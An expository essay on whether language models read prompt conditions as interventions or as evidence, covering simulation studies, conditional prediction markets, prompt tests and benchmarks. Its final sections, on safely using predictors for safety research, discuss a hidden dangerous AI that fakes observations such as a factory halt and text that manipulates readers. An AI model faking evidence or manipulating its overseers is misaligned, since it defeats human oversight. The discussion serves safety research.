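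Even an accurate mark carries some unwanted information. If journals prefer to print trials that found an effect, a trial mark is also evidence of an effect, and the model will learn P(Y | X, a published trial). Marks also help directly only with conditions that someone has randomised. For other conditions, the model has to learn from many marked examples what a trial does in general and apply that to a new variable. The fine-tuning on survey answers gave some evidence that this is possible between similar cases, from some kinds of supermarket product to others.

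### When both kinds of evidence appear together

A mark is useful only if the model relies on it when other evidence contradicts it. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this with a small transformer and simulated worlds based on Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the whole data reverses once a third variable is held fixed. Each test world has a hidden variable that pushes X up and Y down, so high values of X usually go with low values of Y. But X itself raises Y, so forcing X upward makes Y rise, against the trend in the recorded data.

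The model reads a few records from a world and then predicts Y for a given do(X = x). Observational records list the variables' values. Interventional records also state which variable somebody set and to what value, so the model can always tell them apart. Xun asked for predictions at five values of X and fitted a line through them. The model has the sign of the effect right if the line rises, and has copied the correlation if it falls.

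Xun first varied the share of interventional data in training from none to all, while keeping the records in the prompt observational. A larger share made the predicted response to X stronger, but its sign did not improve. One reason is the obstacle described above, that a handful of observational records cannot reveal a hidden cause. Another is that most pairs of variables in these worlds have no hidden cause, so following the correlation is usually right, but the tests used only worlds where it is wrong.

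The more informative results come from models given interventional records on X itself. Xun trained a separate model for each kind of prompt and tested all of them on the same 50 worlds. Nearly flat lines count as neither right nor reversed.

| Records in the prompt | Right sign | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
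| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The four reversals in the last row are about as many as noise in the records would produce. Xun calculated that even the best possible inference from the records would get the sign wrong in 9% of worlds.

The model in the middle row had the evidence it needed but often gave answers that contradicted it. Xun then kept the model's weights and the question fixed and changed only the records in the prompt. Doubling the number of interventional records did not help. Deleting the observational records did, and the model then got the sign right in seven of nine worlds. On average, its slope went from −0.09 times the true slope to +0.56 times.

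Adding observational records back gradually weakened the answers. With four interventional records in the prompt, the model got the sign right in 31 of 37 worlds when there was one observational record, 22 when there were two and 17 when there were four. It reversed the sign in 1, 3 and 11 worlds, respectively.

Xun also tested whether the mere presence of observational records caused the problem. The model got 16 of 33 worlds right with the real records and 25 when zeros replaced their values. Records from another world, or records with their correlations scrambled, gave results in between. So the model responded mainly to the values in the records, and it gave the most weight to the correlations of the world it was being asked about.

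A version with 930 million parameters showed the same pattern, with reversals in 14 of 44 worlds when both kinds of record were present and in 3 of 50 when only interventional records were. But its predicted effects were much smaller overall, and the worlds it got wrong were mostly different from the ones the smaller model got wrong. The study has one author, uses a single family of simulated worlds and contains no ordinary language, so it raises a concern about language models but does not measure how they behave. It suggests an easy check for users who have trial results and want to know the effect of an action, which is to ask the question without the raw correlations in the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

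A further test showed that models can learn a regularity of the simulator as if it were a general rule. In all the training worlds, X raised Y. Xun then tested the models on 50 worlds adapted from CLadder, a published set of causal reasoning problems. X lowers Y in 27 of these worlds. The model trained on interventional records got the sign wrong in 24 of the 27, and the model trained on both kinds of records got it wrong in 25. After retraining with effects in both directions, the interventional model could predict the sign in worlds like those it had trained on, but on the CLadder worlds it still leaned toward positive effects by about as much as before. Xun does not know why. Anyone training a general interventional predictor on simulations would have to look for many such regularities, including unintended ones.

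### Conditional prediction markets

People who want forecasts also ask prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. In a conditional market, everyone gets their money back unless some condition is met. For a condition X, an outcome Y and a price p, a buyer's expected profit is

P(X) · (P(Y | X) − p)

This is zero when p = P(Y | X). A trader who paid P(Y | do(X)) instead would lose money whenever the two differ, so the market rewards conditioning, as the log loss does.

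The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using such markets to make decisions, an idea he calls futarchy. A company's board could run one market on the share price if it dismisses the chief executive and another on the share price if it does not, then choose the option with the higher price. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a forum post from 2015, objected that a society run this way can choose wrongly because the prices are not causal estimates. The blogger Dynomight made the same objection in 2022 and argued it more forcefully in June 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

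In Dynomight's example, traders think that Elon Musk is a slightly poor chief executive of Tesla and that replacing him would raise the share price a little. They have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and wants to ruin him. If the board fires Musk, the rumour is probably true, and the chair may go on to damage the company. The price conditional on his dismissal will therefore be low, even though dismissing him would help. The chair's motive is a confounder, which traders infer from the decision just as a language model infers a crisis from a factory halt.

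A market can favor the worse option even when its prices make the decision and nobody's private motives come into it. Dynomight shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always gives the same result, and there is a 59% chance that the result is heads. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and the market refunds everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If somebody finds out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund. If somebody finds out that it always lands heads, the trader wins.

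Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this as a real market and promised to reveal the nature of coin B a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an issue of Manifold's newsletter, reports that traders pushed coin B to about 90%. The newsletter still defends futarchy and compares the set-up to gerrymandering, a real weakness that careful design can limit. It also reports a rock-paper-scissors match in which a market chose the moves and beat a human player 4–3, which is about what random moves would achieve.

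Hanson first responded in comments below Dynomight's post, saying that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of conditional, whichever that is. When Dynomight asked whether he was claiming that prices converge to P(A | do(B)), Hanson did not say that he was. In a later reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin markets give badly biased prices. He argues that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set a price and before somebody decides, because otherwise the decision reveals nothing that the traders did not know.

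The order of events matters a great deal in a variant that Hanson discusses. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that somebody reveals the nature of coin B. Let q be the probability that B always lands heads. If the market closes first, B gets flipped and pays off with probability q. If the revelation comes first, B gets flipped only when it is sure to win. The two are equally likely, so the fair price p satisfies

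½ (q − p) + ½ q (1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 2q / (1 + q)

For q = 0.59, the price is 74 cents. Choosing by market price would select coin B over coin A, which has a 60% chance of heads, whenever q is above 0.43. The error can therefore lower the chance of heads by far more than the one percentage point in the original example.

Hanson's remedy is to hold a market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with the options of flipping A, flipping B, or waiting. He also wants anyone who knows the decision makers' private information to be able to trade on it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that even without these precautions the bias seldom makes the worse choice look better, and illustrates this by plotting a range of possible correlations.

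*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that a market can create the bias by itself. Its example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and do slightly more harm than good. Suppose traders believe that a country builds such things only in good times. For illustration, let national welfare be 100 in good times and 60 in bad, each equally likely, and let the bull reduce it by 1. If 90% of approvals happen in good times and 90% of rejections in bad, expected welfare is 95 given approval and 64 given rejection, so the market favours the bull by 31 points even though building it lowers welfare by 1.

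The example has a difficulty, because a market that always favours the bull always approves it, and approval then carries no information about the economy. The belief could survive only because the market would never reject the bull, so nobody would lose money on a bet about rejection. Such beliefs could plausibly persist, but the example does not show how often they would arise. The post's real-world evidence comes from Ford, where internal markets on new car features overvalued many unpopular ones. The economists who studied those markets offered a simpler explanation, that Ford had never tested some of the features and may have cancelled the bets.

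### Taking some decisions at random

Dynomight also proves that no payment rule will fix the problem as long as the market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. Two traders might agree about everything that will happen if the market goes ahead but disagree about what the outcome would be if it doesn't. Under any payment rule, they expect the same profit from the same bid, so they will bid the same amount even though they disagree about the effect of the action. The drug records fail for the same reason, since they leave out the cases that would settle the matter.

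Random decisions supply those cases. Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted, because failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This works well if the market would otherwise always approve the bull, because every rejection is then random and bets on rejection settle at the true average. It works much less well if the market already rejects many proposals on their merits. If it would have accepted half of them, random rejections make up only about 5% of all rejections, and the price conditional on rejection hardly changes. A commenter on Hanson's post made this point and suggested making the bets conditional on the decision having been random.

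Deciding a few cases by coin flip has the same weakness if bets are also settled on cases decided in the usual way. In the bronze bull example, flipping a coin in 5% of cases would lower the share of approvals that happen in good times only from 90% to 88%, and the market would still favour the bull by 29 points.

The stronger version settles bets only when the decision is made at random. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* (EDT is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it is evidence for) describes a market that refunds everyone with probability 99.9%, in which case the decision maker uses the prices as they like. With probability 0.1%, the decision maker picks an option at random and the bets count. The price therefore estimates P(Y | do(X)). Dynomight had proposed a similar scheme in 2022, with 5% of projects chosen at random.

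Traders have little reason to do research for a market that will almost certainly refund them. The proposal would make the rewards a thousand times larger. A sponsor who would have spent $10,000 on attracting traders would instead promise $10 million, and pay an insurer slightly more than $10,000 to cover the 0.1% risk of having to pay it. Commenters replied that the traders' own money would still be tied up in bets that rarely pay, when it could be earning interest elsewhere.

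*Futarchy is parasitic* adds a more serious objection, that the scheme lets people buy influence cheaply. Suppose that two firms compete for a government contract, that the bets count 1% of the time, and that officials otherwise choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. The worse firm can bid up its own price. It then wins the contract in a case where its bets count only 0.5% of the time, but wins in a case where they don't count 79% of the time. By the post's calculation, it could lose up to about 160 times the value of the contract when its bets count and still break even on average.

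The post concludes that no market can give causal estimates that people then act on. Its argument shows only that the prices may not come from honest traders. An honest trader's bet still pays only on random decisions, so it still tracks the effect of the action. Whether other traders would correct the prices depends on how much money they are willing to tie up for a small chance of a very large payment, and neither side has tested this in a market with real stakes.

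The scheme also works only when the decision-maker agrees to randomise. A commenter who feared a lawsuit from Apple could not use it, because Apple would not let a lottery decide whether to sue. Dynomight gives a higher-stakes example, the risk of nuclear war if an American president imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would treat the order as a sign of the president's mood and of what else he might do. No government would give such an order by lottery to measure how much of the risk came from the no-fly zone itself.

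## Testing whether a model treats a condition as an intervention

A user can check whether a model treats a condition as an intervention by asking about earlier facts with and without the condition in the prompt. An intervention cannot change earlier facts, so if the answers change, the model has taken the condition as evidence about what caused it. This check works even where nobody can run an experiment to compare the model's forecast with the true effect, as with the no-fly zone.

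### Questions about before and after

A reader can try this with the chip factories and three prompts. The first does not mention a halt. The second states it plainly:

> Last spring the world's chip factories halted production for two months.

The third adds a cause from outside the economy:

> Last spring the world's chip factories halted production for two months because a fault at one supplier had contaminated a gas they all use. The fault had nothing to do with the state of the economy.

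The reader then asks these questions after each prompt:

- How likely is it that a severe economic crisis had begun by the previous winter?
- How likely is it that research institutes are publishing at their normal rate this spring?
- How likely is it that new computers were hard to buy last summer?

The crisis question is upstream of the halt, so the halt could not have changed its answer. The other two questions are downstream. Each question needs a fresh conversation, because a model can take its own earlier answer as evidence.

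The earlier numbers for the factories give these expected readings for the first two questions:

| How the model takes the prompt | Crisis beforehand | Normal publishing a year later |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Something outside the economy imposed a halt | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| A report of a halt exists | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| A halt happened for its usual causes | 0.91 | 0.35 |

The probability of a crisis stays at 0.02 if the model treats the halt as imposed and rises to 0.91 if it conditions on the halt. But a model that ignored the halt would answer 0.02 too, so the test also needs questions about the halt's effects. An imposed halt lowers the publishing forecast by only five points, which random variation could hide. The question about computers is a better check, because a two-month halt should make computers scarce whatever caused it.

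A real model will have its own probabilities, so its answers are best compared with each other and not with the table. The plain prompt is the control. If the model gives a crisis a low probability even after the plain prompt, it may not connect halts with crises, and a low probability after the third prompt is then no evidence that it treated the halt as imposed.

Many answers will fall in between. Let b again be the probability that the model gives to the claim that the cause had nothing to do with the economy. Then

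P(crisis | prompt) = b × 0.02 + (1 − b) × 0.91

An answer of 0.20 implies that b is 0.80, so the publishing forecast should be 0.78. If the model instead gives 0.50, it is either inconsistent or has inferred some other harmful cause, such as a treaty that restricts computing. One upstream question can detect only one confounder, so it helps to ask several.

Statisticians call upstream questions like these negative controls. *The Illusion of Intervention*, which ran the test on simulated people, sets two requirements for them. The condition must have no effect on the answer in a real experiment, and the answer must depend on the unstated facts that the model might be changing. "Is there a crisis now?" fails the first requirement, since a halt can cause a crisis. "Was last winter cold?" meets the first but probably fails the second, because the answer would be the same under either reading.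 Conditions that people can anticipate cause a subtler problem. If a government announces a shutdown in advance, firms will stockpile chips before it starts, so even a real intervention would change some earlier facts.

According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, researchers usually assign treatments to simulated people at random. This balances the profiles that the researcher writes, but the model may still fill in traits the profiles leave out differently for each treatment. Only questions about traits that come before the treatment can show whether it has.

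The size of a shift is the total variation distance between the answers to two versions of a prompt:

½ Σ_z |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 2)|

Here z runs over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, the measure is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes", so it is 0.89 when the estimate of a crisis goes from 0.02 to 0.91. Sampling inflates the measure. If a model is evenly split on a yes-or-no question and the reader collects 30 answers to each version, the two samples will differ by about 0.10 on average even if nothing has changed. With five answers each, they will differ by about 0.25. The reader can see how large this error is by running the same version twice and comparing the results.

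A model is sometimes right to change its estimate of an upstream variable when given a condition. In Alabdulmohsin and Steiner's toy world, 75% of conversations are about the weather and the rest are fairy tales, but a conversation that opens with "It is a sunny day" is equally likely to be either. A model that conditions on this opening gives the weather a probability of 50%, while one that treats it as an intervention gives 75%. The 50% estimate is better for someone who types the opening and wants a natural continuation.

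### Separating the condition from its wording

*Compared to What?* warns that every edit to a prompt also changes its wording, and it measures how much the wording matters. The researchers used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the gender and 14.1% of the time when they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence, a difference within the range of chance. Without the rewording test, the first result would have looked like gender bias. A larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after rewording, a small but statistically significant difference.

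The rewording has to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with. On one question, whether a patient could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the reworded share of the text rose from 5% to 60%. The researchers therefore had another model reword each text by the same proportion as the edit under test.

The researchers then repeated an earlier study that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no decisions about care and four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding colourful language. With two models and five measures of change, this gave 120 comparisons between the edits and a rewording baseline. Only five were significant, all from colourful language on the smaller model. When the researchers instead compared the edits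 with adding one irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment", the style changes seemed to have large effects, probably because they altered far more words than the added sentence did. Swapping gender had no significant effect against either baseline.

The method can detect a real effect. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. Raising the patient's age by one year changed the answers to that question hardly more than rewording did.

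Counting changed answers can also miss a real effect. In a test on biographies of professors and nurses, changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds that a 32-billion-parameter model gave to "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 38%. But the model was nearly certain about most biographies, so the swap changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. Comparing probabilities and the direction they moved revealed the effect clearly.

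Rewording a medical description can change its meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too large and the test too strict. With 100 descriptions, the test may also fail to distinguish a modest effect from the effect of rewording.

A test using the chip factories should include about five paraphrases of each prompt and check whether the estimated chance of a crisis moves in the same direction in nearly all of them. The third prompt is also longer than the second, so a fair comparison would add two sentences unrelated to the cause to the plain prompt, for example about what the factories make.

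Some wording is harder to separate from the condition. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a simulation of cultural differences in which the researchers wrote to simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and to simulated Americans in English. Any difference between the groups could come from the culture or the language. Running all four combinations of nationality and language would help separate their effects.

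### Comparing with real experiments

Asking about something upstream of the condition can reveal that a model is conditioning, but a model that passes this test may still be wrong about the effect. If a randomised experiment has measured the effect, the user can compare the model's prediction with the result.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, did this on a large scale with the public registry of clinical trials. The dataset contains 9,996 comparisons between a treated group and a comparison group from 7,207 trials. The main test used 878 of them, all with yes-or-no outcomes and results posted in 2023 or later. Language models read each trial's registered plan and predicted the difference between the groups.

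A model could predict this difference fairly well without considering the treatment, because the disease, the measured outcome and the kind of comparison group already reveal a lot. Koyun therefore ran every prompt a second time with the treatment hidden, and defined interventional skill as

1 − (mean squared error with the treatment shown) / (mean squared error with it hidden)

This score is zero if knowing the treatment doesn't help. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, scored 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.31. Sampling noise in the trials limits the highest possible score to about 0.82. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B each scored 0.08, with intervals that reached zero. Sonnet 5 looked much stronger on ordinary accuracy. Its error was 57% lower than that of always guessing the average effect, but it was still 46% lower when the model could not see the treatment.

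Koyun also swapped the two groups, which reversed the sign of Sonnet 5's prediction in 86% of the 742 comparisons where it had predicted more than a trivial difference. A simpler statistical model, trained on the registry alone, reversed its sign in only 7% of cases. A model that merely matched the prompt to similar trials would not reverse its predictions so consistently. Replacing the drug with an unrelated one, such as an allergy drug in a trial on heart disease, made Sonnet 5's predictions less accurate than hiding the drug did.

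The prompts in these two tests included group labels from the posted results, which may hint at the outcome. Models may also have read the results of some trials in training. Koyun checked this with 217 comparisons that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen, and the model's skill there was 0.01, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12. That interval is too wide to show whether memory explains the model's skill on the other comparisons. The score of 0.20 probably understates what the model can infer about drugs, because the prompt that hid the treatment still contained much information about it. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the type of drug correctly from that prompt 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

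A good score here does not rule out conditioning. Trials assign treatments at random, so a predictor that recognises a trial and conditions on the treatment should still give the interventional answer. Prompts about ordinary patients who take the drug are a harder test, because doctors choose drugs according to how ill people are. Asking how ill the patients were beforehand, once in a trial and once in ordinary care, would combine Koyun's comparison with the upstream test. If the model is conditioning, its answer should depend on the drug only in ordinary care.

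Accuracy on each group is not enough either, as Li and Ji's study of climate messages showed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) traces the problem to errors that are related to the treatment. In a two-group experiment,

estimated effect = true effect + (mean error with treatment − mean error without it)

If a model simulates sicker patients whenever the prompt mentions the drug, its errors will differ between the two groups, and the estimated effect will include that difference.

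### Reasoning from a stated graph

Most published benchmarks of interventional reasoning test whether a model can work out the consequences of do(X) when the prompt supplies the causal graph, not whether it treats a condition as an intervention. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Its prompts described a graph with two or three variables, stated an intervention on one of them, and asked whether one variable still affected another. If A causes B and someone sets B from outside, the right answer is that A no longer affects B. A model got credit only if it also correctly described the relation that held before the intervention.

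With random letters as names, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was between 0.93 and 1.00 on every combination of graph and intervention, while LLaMA-2's ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Kasetty and colleagues then used names from a collection of real causes and effects. In the two-variable graph, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.90 when there was no familiar relation to recall and 0.57 when a familiar relation pointed to the wrong answer. It made no errors on the two similar tests with three variables. Each score is based on only 15 choices of names. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful because it shows whether a model answers from the stated graph or from its memory of the world.

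Later benchmarks add probabilities and harder questions, but some items don't distinguish conditioning from intervening. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) includes an item in which a husband affects his wife and an alarm clock, and his wife also affects the clock. The alarm rings 42% of the time if he does not set it and 51% if he does. The question is whether setting it makes the alarm more likely to ring, and the correct answer is yes, by nine points. Nothing in the graph influences the husband, so P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are equal, and a model that only conditions will also answer correctly.

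*CounterBench* (2025) includes questions where observing a condition and intervening to set it lead to different answers. In one example, a manager wants to know whether a marketing campaign would raise sales, but seasonal demand influences both the campaign and the sales. *InterveneBench* (2026) tests the design of causal studies in real social systems, and *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can gather causal evidence and act on it.

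A related skill is knowing which causal question a piece of evidence answers. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, wrote 49 pairs of prompts that contained the same evidence but asked different questions. In one pair, researchers send households reminder letters to find out how smart meters affect electricity use. The letters also reduce use in homes that cannot install a meter, because they contain tips on saving energy. This undermines the assumption that the letters work only through the meters, but it has no bearing on whether they also work by leading landlords to renovate. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both prompts correctly. Two people labeled the 98 prompts independently and agreed on 95.

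Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, got only four pairs right when Kong and Li took its highest-scoring answer. A simple classifier, trained on separate examples to read the model's internal state, got 21. Some of that gain came from the training itself, since a similar classifier given only the model's scores for the four possible answers got eight. Classifiers that read the internal states of two other small models got 21 and 18. So these models often contained information that distinguished the two questions, but Qwen2.5's answers rarely reflected it. Kong and Li do not claim that the models use this information when writing, and they did not let the models reason before answering. The study also doesn't cover what would happen under an intervention. It is relevant because a factory halt also counts as evidence of a crisis for some questions and not for others.

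Reasoning from a stated causal graph and predicting as if somebody had set the condition are separate abilities, and the chip example can test both. In the first test, the model gets the graph and the full table of probabilities, and has to calculate the effect of a halt imposed from outside. It can get the right answer, 0.89, by arithmetic. In the second test, the prompt contains neither the graph nor the probabilities, and the model has to forecast the consequences of a halt. The same model might calculate 0.89 in the first test and describe a recession in the second, because nothing in the second prompt triggers the calculation.

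Conversely, a weak model may fail the arithmetic but leave the probability of a crisis unchanged because it infers little from the halt. It would then pass the upstream question for the wrong reason, and the plain prompt would reveal this.

### How far recent models still condition

*The Illusion of Intervention* provides the most direct evidence that post-trained models still treat prompts as observations. In its experiments, the race and other fixed traits of simulated people depended on the treatment. It tested six models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, and most of them simulated substantially different groups of people after different statements or different conversations with a recommendation program.

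The estimated treatment effects also changed as the researchers fixed more facts about each person, and then levelled off. We would expect this if the first estimates had mixed the effect of the treatment with a difference between the imagined groups. Levelling off does not prove that the final estimates are right.

Some details weaken the case. The survey's upstream questions included priorities such as reducing gun violence, and a statement about immigration might change a real person's answers to those. The test of Gemini 3 Flash used only ten simulated people and five answers per version, so sampling noise could account for much of the measured distance. Adding facts may also make a model's answers vary less, which would make the groups look more alike even if the underlying difference stayed the same.

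It is unclear whether better models will condition more or less. In conversations about films, the two models the researchers considered weakest at inference, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B, barely changed their answers to upstream questions. They suggest that stronger models shift more because they are better at inferring a whole person from a few clues. But Gemma-3-4B shifted the most in the survey, so size alone does not predict the result.

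There is also evidence that models can treat a condition as an intervention when the prompt describes an experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 used the treatment in registered trials as something that affects patients. Explaining how the condition came about also corrected several models in the price experiment, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 in the crowdfunding game. Xun's small transformer is evidence against this, because it often followed correlations even when it had records of interventions, but it was not a post-trained language model.

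These results are compatible, because a model that conditions on a description of random assignment, or of a believable outside cause, should come close to the interventional answer. A user in late 2026 should expect a post-trained model to treat a condition in the prompt as an observation by default, and to give better interventional answers when the prompt states what caused the condition and the model can reason at length. The evidence for this default is stronger for simulated people than for other subjects, because researchers have mostly studied simulated people.

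None of these studies tested upstream questions after an openly hypothetical "suppose that", which is how most people ask. A model might treat such a question as an exercise in causal inference and give the textbook answer, but still condition as usual when it writes a scenario. A reader can check for this by asking for a page on the year around the halt without mentioning the crisis. Out of 20 such pages, a model that treats the halt as imposed should describe a crisis that began before the halt in at most one, while a model that conditions on the halt should do so in about 18. If the true rate were 2%, three or more of the 20 pages would describe such a crisis by chance less than 1% of the time.

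## Interventional questions and the safe use of predictors

The halted chip factories come from a proposal for using predictors safely. Hubinger and colleagues wanted very capable predictors to produce research on AI safety, without anyone having to read text that a dangerous AI might have written. One of their ideas was to describe a world in which a disaster had destroyed the chip factories, so that people could work for years before anyone built such an AI. The idea fails if the model infers that a dangerous AI faked the disaster. The plan's safety therefore depends partly on whether the model treats the disaster as observed or imposed.

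### Predicting human researchers

The basic proposal is to ask a predictor for the most useful text that people would write. Hubinger and colleagues think it highly unsafe to ask what another AI would write, since that AI may have harmful aims and an accurate prediction of its words could manipulate readers just as the words themselves could. This is dangerous even if the predictor is not superintelligent. They compare the predictor to a human researcher who tries hard to write exactly what a malicious superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should follow.

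Predictors sometimes treat a text as AI-written even when the prompt doesn't mention an AI author. In one test, an early GPT-3.5 model wrote an article on the future of AI that ended with a line attributing it to an AI writer. This is weak evidence because post-training may have biased the model toward describing itself as an AI.

A user could ask the model what safety researchers will have published by 2050. But if dangerous AI is likely to exist by then, the model may predict text written by that AI, and if it is unlikely to exist, the world was probably safe without this help. Hubinger and colleagues therefore look for prompts that describe a world with slower progress in AI. Besides destroyed chip factories, they suggest broken supply chains, much higher computing prices, a severe solar flare, and even a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. These events need not be desirable,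 but they must slow AI down without being too improbable under the model's beliefs.

Users can't get around the need for a long, quiet period by asking for one year of research at a time and putting each answer into the next prompt. A world where a year's work appears overnight is less probable than one where it takes a year, and each repetition makes the history stranger, until a hidden AI becomes the most likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues prefer to split the problem into parts and give each part its own fairly ordinary prompt.

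### What imposing the disaster would change

Suppose ordinary causes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of halting the factories for 30 years. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a dangerous AI already exists in secret, and that it would certainly fake such a halt because people put halts into prompts. By the odds rule for hidden actors, a predictor that treats the halt as an observation gives the hidden AI a probability of 50%. If the predictor treats the halt as imposed, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000. It also no longer infers an economic crisis, so the researchers in its predictions keep their budgets.

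The 1 in 10,000 remains because imposing a halt does not remove an AI that already exists. Hubinger and colleagues say that no condition about the future can lower this prior probability if the AI could fake any observation. They think the model's estimate of it could be quite high by the time such powerful predictors exist, since even uncertainty about what other laboratories have built would raise it.

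Even after an imposed halt, people in the imagined world could build AIs later in a 30-year history. The halt makes this less likely, and an interventional reading keeps that effect because it runs forward in time. If the chance is 1%, a user who reads 100 independent continuations has a 63% chance of reading at least one from a world that contains such an AI. The risk would not grow in this way if the model's predictions settled whether such AIs appear and only the user were unsure, because then either all the continuations would come from worlds with such an AI or none would.

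### The limit on interventional elicitation

The disaster only describes the setting. The user also has to get the model to write something good, usually by including words such as "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" in the prompt. Suppose the model treated those words as imposed too.

1. A predictor writes an excellent solution only if it gives a reasonable probability to an author who could produce one.
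2. Very few authors could, so this probability is tiny before the model reads the prompt.
3. The title contains no part of the solution, so it can help only as evidence about the author.
4. A title that somebody imposed from outside is not evidence about the author.
5. An imposed title therefore cannot get an excellent solution out of the predictor.

The author is the confounder here, so the two readings differ only in whether the title changes the probability of each possible author.

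The heading "ARC Technical Report", which drew a more serious attempt from GPT-3.5, shows how much observing a heading can differ from adding one. Suppose that 1 writer in 10,000 is a specialist, that specialists use such a heading on 1 document in 20, and that everyone else uses it on 1 in a million. Then a writer who used the heading has an 83% chance of being a specialist. If somebody else added the heading to a randomly chosen writer's page, the chance would still be 0.01%, and the model should predict what a puzzled non-specialist would write.

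Step 3 fails for prompts that contain part of the work. A mediocre mathematician who finds three correct lemmas on the page can get further than one who starts from nothing. The lemmas still help under an interventional reading, because their help does not depend on any inference about the author. Step 1 may fail for post-trained models if their training has taught them to give their best attempt regardless of who the author appears to be. The argument is strongest for base models and for prompts that only praise or label the text to come.

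Imposing the solution itself instead of its title runs into the same difficulty. An intervention that makes a document correct has to specify which correct document it produces. The natural choice is to draw from the correct documents that authors might write, but that is conditioning on correctness, which brings back the inference about authors.

A predictor that infers a capable human author from a prompt also infers a capable AI author in the same way. A title claiming a full solution is evidence for both, and if both are equally likely to use it, it doesn't change their relative odds. Only events before anyone wrote the document can then make the human more likely than the AI.

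### Imposing the background and conditioning on the author

This suggests a mixed reading, in which the model treats the halt as imposed but still takes the title as evidence. With a for the author, x for the title and b for the background event, the probability of an author is:

P(a | do(b), x) ∝ P(a | do(b)) · P(x | a, do(b))

Suppose that people left alone for 30 years have a 5% chance of solving the problem and publishing under that title, and that any dangerous AI, whether it exists already or appears later, would certainly publish a fake solution. In the first row of the table, people have a 1 in a million chance of solving the problem within a year.

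| How the model reads the prompt | Hidden AI, before the title | Any dangerous AI as author, after the title |
|---|---|---|
| No halt, title appears next year | 0.01% | 99% |
| Halt observed, title appears after 30 years | 50% | 95% |
| Halt imposed, title appears after 30 years | 0.01% | 17% |

Nearly all of the 17% comes from AIs that appear later. The difference between the last two rows depends on the assumption that a hidden AI would fake the halt. If it did so in only 1 case in 100, observing the halt would give 29% instead of 95%, and it would matter much less whether the halt was imposed or observed.

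The improvement also depends on people having a realistic chance of doing the task. If they had only a 0.1% chance of solving the problem in 30 years, the AI's share would be 91% even with an imposed halt. Hubinger and colleagues similarly accept that conditioning cannot safely obtain work that no conceivable group of people could do. They also advise against asking for more than the model can produce, because that raises the risk without improving the answer. A user could try increasingly demanding prompts and stop when the answers no longer improve.

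No current way of writing a prompt reliably produces the mixed reading, in which the model treats some statements as interventions and others as evidence. The model would have to distinguish the two, much as it must distinguish its own words from a user's to avoid self-delusion. Stating an outside cause for the halt might mark it as an intervention, but only if the model treats that cause as true. A 30-year halt also needs a cause that makes sense within the imagined world, because people there would investigate it, and their findings would affect what they wrote.

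A user could test for the mixed reading by asking upstream questions about the halt and a question about the author, whose estimated expertise should rise when the user adds the title to the prompt. This test would not detect whether the model has inferred a hidden AI, since a competent one would leave the past looking normal.

If users could intervene on events directly, they could impose the absence of dangerous AI and remove both the prior risk and the later one. A prompt can state only that no such AI has been reported, which would also be true if one were hiding successfully. Even a true intervention would leave an odd world, in which people kept trying to build powerful AI and kept failing for no reason they could find.

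### Answers that change what they predict

A predictor's answer can affect the outcome it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that predicts a fall in share prices, which leads its users to sell and makes prices fall. If it had predicted a rise, people might have bought and made that come true. A model does not learn which answer to prefer from records of the past, because no outcome in them depended on what the model said.

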